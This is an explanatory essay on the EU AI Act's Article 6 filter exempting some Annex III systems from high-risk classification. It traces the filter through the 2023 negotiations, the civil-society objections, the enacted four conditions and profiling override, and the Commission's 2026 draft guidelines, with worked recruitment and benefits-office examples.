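# The Article 6 exemption from high-risk classification in the EU AI Act, and what civil-society groups concluded about it

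## The original high-risk list and the two exemptions proposed before the negotiations

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a handful of practices, leaves most software with few obligations, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Article 6 defines which systems are high-risk. Its third paragraph, as enacted, contains an exemption, or filter, that lets a company conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it has one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list.

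*Guidance on Classification and Conformity Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems*, a legal guide from early 2023, lists the requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These are the Act's main duties, and none of them apply to a system that the filter exempts.

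Those duties fall mostly on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A public authority that builds its own software can be a provider too. The list of sensitive uses is Annex III. It has eight areas, among them education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services, with particular uses under each, such as filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. (AI in products such as lifts and medical devices can become high-risk by a separate route, through product-safety law. The filter does not apply there.)

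EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt their own version. Their negotiators then work out a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission as broker. For the AI Act, they worked from a four-column table. The 25 September 2023 edition, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets the three opening versions of Article 6 next to a draft compromise.

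### The Commission's list

In April 2021, the Commission proposed a one-sentence rule that, in addition to systems covered by the product-safety route, "AI systems referred to in Annex III shall also be considered high-risk". The rule included no further test or exceptions. The Commission had weighed the severity and probability of harm when it drew up the list, and providers could not reassess them for their own products.

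Point 5(a) of Annex III, for example, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. In recital 37, the Commission explained that people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are in a weak position towards the authority, so a bad system can damage their livelihood and their rights. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but are not binding like the articles.) The Commission's reasoning depends on the applicant's situation, not on how sophisticated or influential the software is.

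The Commission's scheme still placed a good deal of trust in providers. For every area of Annex III except biometrics, *Guidance on Classification and Conformity Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems* describes a conformity assessment by internal control, in which the provider checks that it has met the requirements, with no outside body involved. Providers also defined their system's intended purpose, which determined whether it fell on the list. But if that purpose was listed, the provider could not decide that the requirements did not apply.

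One weakness of the scheme was that the Commission could add uses to Annex III but not remove them. Parliament and the Council both fixed this in Article 7 by letting the Commission delete a use that no longer belonged there. Deletion would have been a public act covering every system with that use. In 2022 and 2023, both institutions also wrote a filter, which applies to individual products.

### The Council's purely accessory test

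The member states feared that the list would cover too many systems. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that put the draft before ministers, describes an "additional horizontal layer" on top of Annex III. This layer was meant to exclude systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. The Council adopted this position unanimously on 6 December 2022.

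The Council's rule treats an Annex III system as high-risk unless its output is "purely accessory" to the action or decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The test is how much the output matters to whoever takes the decision, and the Council set the threshold in recital 32 at "negligible or minor relevance". Its examples were translation for informative purposes and document management. The Council added that profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, should "not typically" count as accessory, which leaves room for exceptions.

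An earlier draft, circulated by the Czech presidency of the Council in September 2022 and included in the Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, was stricter in one respect. Under that draft, a system was high-risk if its output took effect immediately, without a human needing to validate it, or if its output was the sole basis for a human decision or more than accessory to it. The final text dropped the first condition. This may not have mattered much, since output that takes effect by itself is hard to describe as accessory to anything, but a provider would have found the explicit rule harder to dispute.

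Under the Council's proposal, the Commission would define what counted as "purely accessory" within a year of the Act's entry into force. It would do so in implementing acts, which are binding rules that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. The Council also wanted the Act to apply only 36 months after entry into force, so providers would have had about two years with the detailed rules before their duties began. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, commended the Council's decisions on high-risk classification but remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the law.

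The Council's version of Article 6 set out no procedure for using the exemption. A provider did not have to notify anyone or write down its reasons. The duty to register in the EU database covered high-risk systems, so an exempted one would not have appeared there. The Council added a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market. But to complain about a wrongly exempted system, a person would first have had to find out that the system existed and that its provider had exempted it.

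### Parliament's significant risk test

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The amendments, which EUR-Lex publishes beside the Commission's wording, made an Annex III system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights or, for critical infrastructure, to the environment. The Council's text instead treated a listed system as high-risk unless the provider had a reason to take it out of that class. This difference would probably have mattered most in a dispute, when someone had to show that a system was wrongly classified.

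Parliament defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Whether a risk is significant depends on its severity, intensity, probability and duration taken together, and on whether it can affect one person, many people or a particular group. In recital 32 Parliament added that a significant risk might be a grave harm that is unlikely to befall any one person, or a mild one that is likely to affect a group over a long time. Both examples widen the class of high-risk systems. The definition lists the factors a provider should consider, but neither it nor the examples set a threshold.

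The Commission was supposed to fill the gap with guidelines six months before the Act entered into force, after consulting a new EU AI Office. As drafted, that deadline was impossible to meet. The Act would enter into force twenty days after its publication, so the guidelines would have been due months before the law was published and before the AI Office it would create could exist. Parliament presumably meant six months before the Act's later date of application.

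The Council's test also measures how much a system's output contributes to a decision, while Parliament's measures the harm that could follow. Software that settles a trivial matter on its own is not accessory, so it would have stayed in the high-risk class under the Council's version, but it could have left under Parliament's because little harm could follow. A minor input to a grave decision would more likely be exempt under the Council's test, whereas under Parliament's the provider would have to consider what happens to people when that input is wrong.

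Parliament went well beyond the Council in the procedure it proposed. Before marketing its system, a provider that saw no significant risk would have to send a reasoned notification to the national supervisory authority, or to the AI Office if the system was meant for two or more member states. Parliament suggested in recital 32a that the notification could be a one-page summary on a standard template from the Commission. The authority would then have three months to object, with reasons, if it thought the provider had misclassified the system, and the provider could appeal with further arguments. If the authority did not object, the provider's classification would stand, although the authority could still intervene later if the system turned out to present a risk. Every year the authorities would report to the AI Office how many notifications they had received, in which areas, and what they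 had decided.

Under recital 32a, providers could market a system at any time after notifying the authority, without waiting for approval. But under Article 6(2b), a provider could be fined if it misclassified its system and marketed it before the authority's three-month deadline for objecting. The two provisions were compatible, but they fit together awkwardly. A provider that notified on 1 March, started selling on 2 March and received an objection on 20 May could be fined for sales that recital 32a had allowed. If it had instead waited until June and heard nothing, it would have been safe from this particular fine, even if its classification later proved wrong. A cautious company would have treated the three months as a waiting period, while one that was confident or in a hurry could have accepted the risk of a fine.

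The size of that risk is not quite clear, because Parliament did not say which level of fine applied. The general fine for breaches was €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The fine rose to €20 million or 4% for failures of data governance or transparency, and a provider that had wrongly thought itself exempt might well have neglected those duties too.

### A translation tool in a benefits office

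The Council's own example is useful for comparing all three texts. Suppose a company sells a tool that translates benefit claimants' letters, payslips and medical certificates so that a caseworker who does not read their language can decide their claims.

The first question is whether Annex III covers the tool at all. A general translation program that the office happens to use is not meant for evaluating eligibility, so it would fall outside point 5(a) in every version. The company in this example sells its tool for use in eligibility decisions, so it is at least arguable that point 5(a) covers it, and what follows assumes that it does.

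| Opening text | Who decides | On what test | Likely result | Who sees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | The legislators, through the list | Is the use in Annex III? | High-risk | Anyone who consults the EU database |
| Council, 2022 | The provider | Is the output purely accessory to the decision? | Probably exempt | Nobody outside the company, unless an authority investigates |
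| Parliament, 2023 | The provider, subject to objection | Does the system pose a significant risk of harm? | Uncertain | The national authority or the AI Office |

The Commission's approach looks heavy-handed for translation software, which is the kind of case the Council had in mind. But the Council's approach is less sound than its recital suggests, because the importance of a translation depends on how it is used. The output is informative and minor when a caseworker uses it to get the gist of a covering letter. But if the only evidence of a disability is a certificate that the caseworker can read only in machine translation, a wrong word may decide the claim. The provider has to classify the same software for both uses before it knows how a buyer will use it.

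Parliament's test deals with that problem more directly because it is based on consequences, but it doesn't settle the question either. Most mistranslations would be harmless, but a few could cost someone their income, and over thousands of files a few such errors become likely. A provider could write an honest page arguing either way. The practical difference is that under Parliament's text an official would have received that page.

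*AIA Trilogue Topics*, a commentary published during the negotiations by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, tests both filters on a more serious case than translation, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a flawed system to predict fraud and wrongly pursued families. ALLAI links the affair to 14,000 children taken from their homes, to bankruptcies and a suicide, and to the resignation of the Dutch government. It also concedes that the software was one cause among several, alongside political pressure and alleged institutional racism. This concession is central to its argument, because some people had described the system as a mere accessory to the scandal, and a provider could have described it the same way beforehand to escape the high-risk rules.

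The example is a weaker objection to the Council's wording than ALLAI suggests. Predicting which families will commit fraud looks very much like profiling, which the Council said should not typically count as accessory. It would also be hard to argue that such a system posed no significant risk under Parliament's definition. The example works better as a warning about who applies the test. Staff at the tax authority were under pressure to deploy quickly and tended to accept the system's predictions uncritically. If the authority had also been the provider, it would have been the first to judge whether its own system was risky.

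ALLAI advised the negotiators to drop both filters and return to the Commission's list, but by then neither Parliament nor the Council held that position. Both had an exemption in their mandates when the first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, straight after Parliament's vote. The Commission, which had written the stricter rule, took part in the talks but had no vote on the law. Parliament and the Council disagreed about the test for exemption and about whether any authority should be notified when it was used. The civil-society groups that issued a joint statement that September opposed the exemption itself, which both sides supported.

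## The autumn 2023 dispute and the compromise

The joint statement appeared on 7 September 2023 with 118 signatories. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, coordinated it with the digital-rights group Access Now and BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations. The list of supporters that Amnesty International published with *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* includes the Chaos Computer Club, two Swedish pensioners' associations and the Swedish Asthma and Allergy Association. The signatories demanded only that the legislators reject the Council's and Parliament's changes to Article 6 and go back to the Commission's text.

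### What the 118 organisations argued

Their main argument was that companies that would have to obey the law could "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them". In EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), which announced the statement, the three lead organisations added that companies have a profit motive to understate their systems' risks.

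The Commission's scheme already involved a conflict of interest, because most providers would have checked their own compliance, and the filter made it worse. Under the Commission's scheme, providers would still have had to do the compliance work, keep the documentation and appear in the database. A provider that exempts itself under the filter avoids the high-risk requirements with a single judgement, so it has much more to gain from a lenient one.

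The groups also predicted that nobody would know for certain which systems were high-risk, and that member states would reach different answers, fragmenting the single market. This objection is stronger against Parliament's test, which had no threshold, than against the Council's, which the Commission was supposed to spell out in binding rules. The Commission's list also left some doubt, because a provider still had to work out whether its system's purpose matched a listed use. The filter adds a harder question, because the provider also has to estimate influence or harm.

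Two further predictions were that national authorities would lack the resources to monitor self-assessments, and that unscrupulous developers would escape the rules while responsible ones paid to follow them. For example, if two companies sell universities near-identical software for grading entrance tests, one might accept that its product is high-risk and pay for the risk management and documentation, while the other declares its product exempt and charges less. The honest company would lose customers until an authority stepped in, which an understaffed authority might never do.

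The claim about lobbying is the weakest part of the statement. The signatories blamed "Big Tech and other industry players" for the loophole but cited no document or meeting. Industry certainly lobbied on the filter that autumn, but the member states had their own worry that the list would be too long, and the exemption could be a good idea regardless of who first asked for it.

The signatories mentioned Parliament's notification procedure only in an endnote. They treated both filters as the same loophole and wanted both removed. This position was consistent, but they named no second-best option. Both institutions were committed to some exemption, so the remaining question was which safeguards to attach to it. Notification was the only proposed safeguard that would have given an official the provider's reasons at the outset.

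Later that month, another coalition made a point that the first statement had left out. Its open letter, Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, which three European civil-liberties and civil-society organisations drafted, addressed the bodies that use AI systems as well as those that build them. Parliament wanted users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before switching them on, but that duty would also disappear if the provider exempted its system. A police force or benefits office could then use the system without assessing its effect on those rights, relying on its supplier's judgement.

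The letter overstates this slightly when it says public authorities escape "all AI Act obligations", since the Act's bans and some of its transparency rules apply to systems that are not high-risk. But its main point is sound. The exemption matters considerably more than a dispute over paperwork for software companies, because it can affect people who have no dealings with the supplier, such as someone whose claim a public authority refuses.

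### The Presidency's draft of 25 September

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states. Its draft compromise, in a Council note of 25 September, classified every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk by default, unless it "exceptionally" posed no significant risk of harm. The draft took the default from the Council's version of the Act and the standard of harm from Parliament's. The Presidency wrote three conditions to replace the two open-ended tests, and a system that met any one of them would be exempt.

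A system could qualify for the exemption by performing a narrow procedural task of low complexity, such as classifying or labelling files. The Presidency reasoned that such tasks are so generic that doing them in a sensitive area adds no risk. A system could also qualify by confirming or improving an "accessory factor" of a human assessment without replacing the assessment, since it then only added a layer to work a person was already doing. The remaining condition covered preparatory tasks, on the ground that later steps typically lower the risk.

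This case for a filter was fuller than the Council's in 2022, when the Council said little more than that some systems in the listed areas might be harmless. It has some force, because there is little benefit in making a company build a full risk-management system around a program that sorts uploaded PDFs into transcripts and reference letters.

But the Presidency's reasoning about generic tasks is too hasty. If software files an asylum seeker's medical report under "miscellaneous" and the official never opens that folder, the error is serious because the office uses the software in asylum cases. Preparatory tasks raise a similar problem, since later steps make them safer only if someone carries out those steps carefully, which the tax authority's staff often failed to do in the Dutch benefits scandal.

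The Presidency also took a stricter position on profiling than the Council had in 2022. A listed system that profiled people would now always count as posing a significant risk, whichever condition it met. Many of the uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people, so this rule meant that the filter could not exempt much of the list.

The compromise dropped Parliament's notification procedure. Instead, a provider would document its assessment before marketing the system and show it to the authorities on request. It would also register the system in the EU database, with its intended purpose, the condition for exemption it relied on and a short summary of the grounds. A market surveillance authority that had sufficient reason to doubt the classification would have to evaluate the system and, if it found the system to be high-risk, order the provider to comply. The authority could also carry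 out its own checks, using the database as a guide.

A public entry with reasons might have been more useful to a journalist or a campaign group than a notification in an official's files. It was a worse arrangement for anyone harmed by a misclassified system in its first months on the market, because no authority had to look at the entry. The draft also left exempted systems in biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing and migration out of the register, though this provision was in square brackets, which marked points still to be settled. A provider in those areas would have disclosed its reasons only when an authority asked for them.

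The rules on fines were lenient too. Under the draft, a provider could be fined if it failed to correct its system by the authority's deadline, or if it had misclassified the system "to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. If the misclassification was an honest mistake, or the authority could not prove otherwise, the provider could therefore have sold the system for a year, corrected it by the deadline, and paid no fine. Parliament's fine had covered a shorter period but had not depended on the provider's motive.

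In the same package, the Presidency offered to drop the Council's exemptions for small companies in credit scoring and in life and health insurance, because the effect of a harmful system on people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company". The Presidency was evidently willing to drop exemptions that were unrelated to risk.

The note to the member states identified one remaining disagreement on classification. Parliament wanted to change the three conditions to give providers "more flexibility" to decide whether their systems were high-risk, although it had proposed by far the stricter procedure. A likely reason is that Parliament's own test let a provider give any good reason why its system posed no significant risk, whereas under the Presidency's draft a harmless system that met none of the conditions would have stayed high-risk. If Parliament now won looser conditions without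 getting back its early check by an authority, providers would benefit from both sides' concessions.

The Presidency asked the governments' representatives in Brussels whether they could accept some loosening. On 29 September, the representatives gave the Presidency a revised mandate with some flexibility.

### Parliament's lawyers object

The negotiators met in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October. They approved the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act* report, but could not agree on which systems would have to meet them. In a note of 17 October, the Council of the EU called the talks on classification "inconclusive" and said that the Presidency would return to the subject on 24 October with its existing mandate.

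Between the two meetings, Parliament's lawyers raised doubts about the filter, which the news site Euractiv reported. Publyon, a public-affairs consultancy, wrote that the lawyers had challenged the filter's legality and that policymakers seemed to have largely ignored them.

On 26 October, Parliament registered a request under the EU's access-to-documents rules for its Legal Service's opinion on the high-risk classification "filters". Parliament replied that the Legal Service had not produced a formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which Parliament had since placed on its public register as EP-PE_AVS(2023)3467. *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) reproduces the reply.

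The press overstated the status of this non-paper, because a non-paper is a discussion document with no official standing. The lawyers did have doubts, however, and even a formal opinion would not have bound the negotiators. The non-paper's subject suggests that the lawyers looked at the whole mechanism. In the September draft, Article 6 contained the provider's procedure, Article 7 the Commission's power to change the conditions, and Annex III the conditions.

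The members of Parliament who led the negotiations kept the filter anyway. Euractiv reported that they circulated a new version of the classification rules "despite a contrary legal opinion", in an article excerpted in *AI Act* (2023) by the Portuguese consumer-law association apDC. According to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* summary, their version exempted systems that had minimal influence on a decision, improved on human work, identified decision patterns or performed preparatory tasks. It kept the profiling override, let market surveillance authorities fine providers for misclassification and let the Commission adjust the criteria in some circumstances.

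Businesses were also unhappy, but because they thought the profiling override was too broad. On 23 October, the day before the next trilogue, DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, published an open letter asking the negotiators to narrow it so that profiling would make a system high-risk only when it had significant legal effects on individuals.

DOT Europe's concern was reasonable, since data-protection law defines profiling broadly and some profiling has trivial results. But under its wording, the provider would have been the first to judge whether the legal effects were significant. The profiling override was the only part of the September draft that a provider could not avoid by judging its own system's risks favourably, and DOT Europe's wording would have made it depend on the same kind of judgement.

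### The deal of 24 October

The negotiators settled the classification rules in Brussels on 24 October. They did not agree that day on foundation models, governance or the list of banned practices. A Council of the EU note dated 24 November contains the agreed text of Article 6.

Article 6(2) restores the Commission's one-sentence rule from 2021 word for word, as the 118 organisations had asked. Article 6(3) then limits that rule. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets at least one of four conditions.

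| Point | Presidency's draft, 25 September | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural tasks | Exempt if narrow and of low complexity | Exempt if narrow |
| Improving human work | Exempt if the system confirms or improves an accessory factor of a human assessment without replacing it | Exempt if the system improves the result of a human activity that is already complete |
| Decision patterns | No condition | Exempt if the system detects patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier ones, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review |
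| Preparatory tasks | Exempt | Exempt |
| Profiling | Overrides the conditions | Overrides the conditions |
| Commission's power to change the conditions | No specific limits | Only on certain evidence, and without lowering overall protection |

The loss of "of low complexity" matters because a narrow task can still be difficult. Deciding whether two applications in different languages come from the same person is narrow and arguably procedural, but it is not simple, and software that gets it wrong may block a genuine applicant. An authority could have rejected the exemption for complexity alone under the September wording, but under the agreed wording it would have to show that the task was not narrow or not procedural. The deleted phrase was vague, and providers and authorities would have argued about it, but it could only have made the exemption smaller.

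The revised condition on human work allows a system to improve the main result of somebody's work, where the earlier version limited it to an accessory factor. But the revision also requires the person to have finished that work first, which rules out software that shapes an assessment still in progress.

The compromise also added the condition on decision patterns, which covers, for instance, software that shows a benefits office that one caseworker rejects far more claims than the others. The lead MEPs' version had this condition and the Presidency's September draft did not, so it probably came from Parliament's side. Adding it and deleting the phrase gave providers more of the flexibility that Parliament had wanted. The compromise did not restore Parliament's notification procedure. Providers would still document their assessment and register the system, as the Presidency had proposed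 in September.

DOT Europe did not get its change either. The agreed text makes a listed system high-risk whenever it profiles people, even without significant legal effects.

Some early accounts of the deal misdescribed how it worked. The law firm Morgan Lewis told clients in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (26 October 2023) that a system had to satisfy all four conditions, whereas the agreed text requires only one. Hardly any system could satisfy all four, so the filter would have been close to useless on the firm's reading. The firm was probably working from second-hand reports, so its mistake is not good evidence that the wording was unclear. It reasonably asked what burden of proof a provider would have to meet to show that its system qualified. The agreed article requires the provider to document its assessment but sets no standard of proof.

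Morgan Lewis also described one issue as still open. The Commission wanted to be able to exempt systems that posed no significant risk but met none of the four conditions. The negotiators seem to have settled this by early November. Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 November 2023* (2023) reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, briefed the responsible committees on the agreement, which would let the Commission adapt the conditions through delegated acts. The Commission can use such acts to amend parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects.

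The September draft had simply allowed the Commission to update the conditions. The text in the November note limits that power. The Commission may add or loosen a condition only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if it has evidence of the same quality that doing so is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

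The Commission also had to publish guidelines before the rules applied, as in the September version, but these now had to include a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that were and were not high-risk. This partly addressed the complaint about legal certainty, but not the conflict of interest, because the provider still made the first decision about whether a system was high-risk.

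When the Presidency prepared the final trilogue, it listed twelve topics that still needed a political decision, including the banned practices, the exceptions for law enforcement and the level of fines. The classification rules were not on the list, and the Presidency asked the governments only to confirm them. The trilogue began on 6 December, and on 8 December the negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the whole Act, including the filter and its four conditions.

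## How the enacted exemption works

The compromise became law as part of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added three paragraphs on product safety to Article 6. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows that it left paragraphs 3 to 8, which contain the exemption, unchanged.

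Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. It missed that date and published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gives 23 June as the closing date for the consultation, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported a target of the end of 2026 for the final version, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

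### The general test and the four conditions

Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, keeps the rule agreed in October 2023. Its first subparagraph exempts a listed system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. The next subparagraph applies this rule to a system that meets any of the four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects decision patterns, or performs a preparatory task.

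Under Recital 53, an AI system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact "on the substance, and thereby the outcome" of that decision, whether a person or a machine makes it (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*).

Readings differ on how the general test relates to the conditions. The European Commission treats the conditions as the whole test, with no separate assessment of risk by the provider. It calls them exhaustive and alternative, so a system is exempt if it meets any one of them, even if some risk remains, and is otherwise high-risk, even if it is harmless. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, presents the conditions as examples of systems that pose no significant risk. On the second reading, a provider could exempt a harmless system that met none of them. Recital 53 gives this reading some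 support, because it mentions systems that do not substantially harm people's interests as an alternative to systems that do not influence decisions.

The Commission's reading is probably better, mainly because Article 6(6) lets the Commission add a condition when it has evidence that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. That power would be of little use if the providers of those systems could already exempt themselves under the general test.

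The exemption can also be read more strictly, so that a provider must meet a condition and then show that its system poses no significant risk. The grammar allows this because the subparagraph with the conditions only makes the first subparagraph "apply", and the first subparagraph contains the risk test. The Commission rejects this reading but keeps part of it. It wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. A provider whose tool performs a small task that determines the outcome of many cases would therefore be unwise to rely only on the task being "narrow". The Commission's reading does not cover harm unrelated to a decision, such as a document sorter leaking applicants' medical files.

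### How the Commission reads each condition

The recital gives three examples of a narrow procedural task: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. The Commission excludes tasks that involve value judgements. In its visa example, software may scan an applicant's file, convert it to text, put the documents in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It may not hide documents, rank them by merit, label them "useful" or "less useful", or suggest a next step.

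These limits deal with software designed to steer an official. A sorter that misfiles a document by mistake makes no value judgement, so it would stay exempt, and the objection to the Presidency's reasoning about generic tasks still holds. The Commission also thinks that a system could be exempt if it detects incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant. This is harder to accept, because a form returned in error can make somebody miss a deadline, and the example does not mention an official checking it first.

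The condition on improving human work requires that a person has finished the work, that the work had a result, and that the software refines that result without replacing it. The Commission points out that the legislators chose the word "improve" and not "review". The software may not aim at a materially different result, and its changes should not affect the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned. Yet the Commission's examples of acceptable systems include ones that flag errors and contradictions in finished work. Such flags are useful because the author sometimes changes the conclusion after seeing them, which can change someone's legal position. The examples fit these limits only if the Commission distinguishes between changes the software makes and changes a person makes in response, and the final guidelines would be clearer if they stated that distinction.

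The Commission accepts that software can play a more substantive part under the condition on decision patterns, because a discrepancy it finds may lead a person to replace the original assessment. But the human assessment must be complete before the software analyses it. The software may compare that assessment with earlier decisions but not propose a new one, and it must flag each discrepancy and give information about it. The reviewer must consider what the original assessor considered, as well as the software's output.

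A preparatory task takes place before the assessment starts, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The Commission considers the part the task plays and how close it comes to the final human decision. A tool that shows a benefits caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines could qualify because it does not analyse the claim, but a tool that recommends a result for a particular claimant does not. Search is harder to classify. The recital lists searching as a preparatory task, but a search tool that ranks forty documents by relevance in effect assesses their usefulness, which the Commission does not allow in a narrow procedural task. Its provider would have to argue that the ranking has very little effect on the assessment, which is doubtful if the caseworker reads only the first page of results.

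### The profiling override

A system that meets a condition for exemption is still high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data-protection law. That definition covers evaluating aspects of a person such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always process data automatically, so the provider has to check whether its system uses personal data and evaluates the person. In the Commission's view, sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting what they will do is. Customs software that estimates the risk of a shipment from its route, contents and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

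Profiling rules out the exemption even when the person profiled is not the person the decision concerns. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring patterns and, in doing so, evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. The condition on decision patterns could cover this software, but it is high-risk because it profiles the interviewers.

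This example is hard to reconcile with recital 53, which illustrates the same condition with a system that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. Checking whether one teacher grades oddly is very close to evaluating that teacher's performance at work. The Commission appears to resolve this by keeping the analysis away from individuals. Its exempt system in a benefits office does not evaluate staff, and its exempt audit of hiring decisions uses anonymised data. On that approach, software that flags a benefits caseworker for rejecting far more claims than the others might well be high-risk, although this is an obvious use of the condition. The condition would then cover much less than its wording suggests.

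### Human involvement and combined systems

The Commission rejects the argument that a system cannot be high-risk because a person always takes the final decision. Annex III lists purposes, and a person who checks the output does not change the system's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so oversight can hardly exempt a system from that class. The person's role counts only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory, or improves finished work. This removes what would have been the easiest argument for exempting almost any system. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the Commission's position as one of the draft's most significant clarifications.

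The draft also limits providers' ability to escape high-risk classification by splitting a product into modules that each look too minor to count. It treats modules that together serve an Annex III purpose and materially influence a decision as one high-risk system, even if some would have been exempt alone. The same rule covers AI agents that work through linked actions. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case.

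The rule is easy to apply when one company designs all the parts, but harder when an employer buys a CV parser from one firm and connects it to another firm's ranking tool, because the parser's provider may not have intended that use. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an exempt system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, so in this case they may fall to the employer. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

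### Three recruitment tools

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular those that place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates.

A tool that sorts incoming applications into separate folders for PDFs, scanned letters and videos is clearly exempt, because it describes the applications without judging them. The Commission is less clear about which condition applies. In one passage it treats converting file formats as a preparatory task. In another it calls organising CVs in a searchable database a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks. Freshfields also confuses the two conditions, listing a tool that writes job descriptions under preparatory tasks when the Commission considers it procedural. A provider can safely claim both conditions, since the Commission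 accepts that one task may meet both. The provider would lose the exemption if it sold the sorter as the front end of a ranking tool, and might lose it if the sorter put applications it could not read in a folder that recruiters never open.

There is a stronger argument for exempting a tool that polishes a recruiter's finished assessment. A recruiter might interview a candidate, write a page of notes and run it through the tool before sending it to the manager who will decide. This use fits the condition on improving human work well. The recital's example is software that improves a text somebody has already drafted, and the Commission accepts that an assessment can be a completed activity, so the open hiring decision need not rule out the exemption. The notes are full of personal data, but a tool that only corrects the prose does not evaluate the candidate, so it does not profile anyone.

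But none of the Commission's recruitment examples relies on this condition, and polishing text can change its meaning. If the recruiter writes that a candidate "was slow but got there in the end" and the tool turns this into "reached the right answer after careful thought", the candidate will seem better to the manager. A tool that fixes spelling and layout is probably exempt, one that rewrites for tone is doubtful, and one that adds a suitability score is high-risk. The provider's advertising matters too, because a system's intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its sales material, so a company that advertises "sharper hiring decisions" will struggle to persuade an authority that its product only edits text.

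A tool that ranks candidates is clearly high-risk. The Commission gives the example of one that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a "top 5". The recruiters may override the ranking, but it is still a primary input to their decision. Such a tool very likely also profiles the candidates, which would rule out the exemption even if the tool met one of its conditions. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about software that searches online profiles and builds a shortlist from criteria recruiters chose themselves, such as years of experience.

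In less clear cases, the Commission's examples suggest that classification depends more on whether the software exercises judgement than on how much its output matters. The Commission exempts a tool that checks applicants' bar membership against the official register, returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and refers any problems to staff. For a job that requires bar membership, that answer can matter more than any ranking. Yet a system that tests whether would-be pilots meet the vision thresholds for passenger flights is high-risk. The likely reason is that the first tool looks up an existing answer, while the vision system has to produce one. This distinction is workable but differs slightly from the one in recital 53, which refers to the effect on the decision.

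### Documentation and later checks

A provider that considers its system exempt must document its assessment before marketing the system, and must register the system, but it does not need anyone's approval. The Commission expects the document to describe the system's purpose and explain why Annex III covers it, which condition it meets, and why it does not profile people. Although the Act sets no standard of proof, the Commission writes that a provider may use the exemption if it "can demonstrate" that a condition is met, which puts the burden of proof on the provider.

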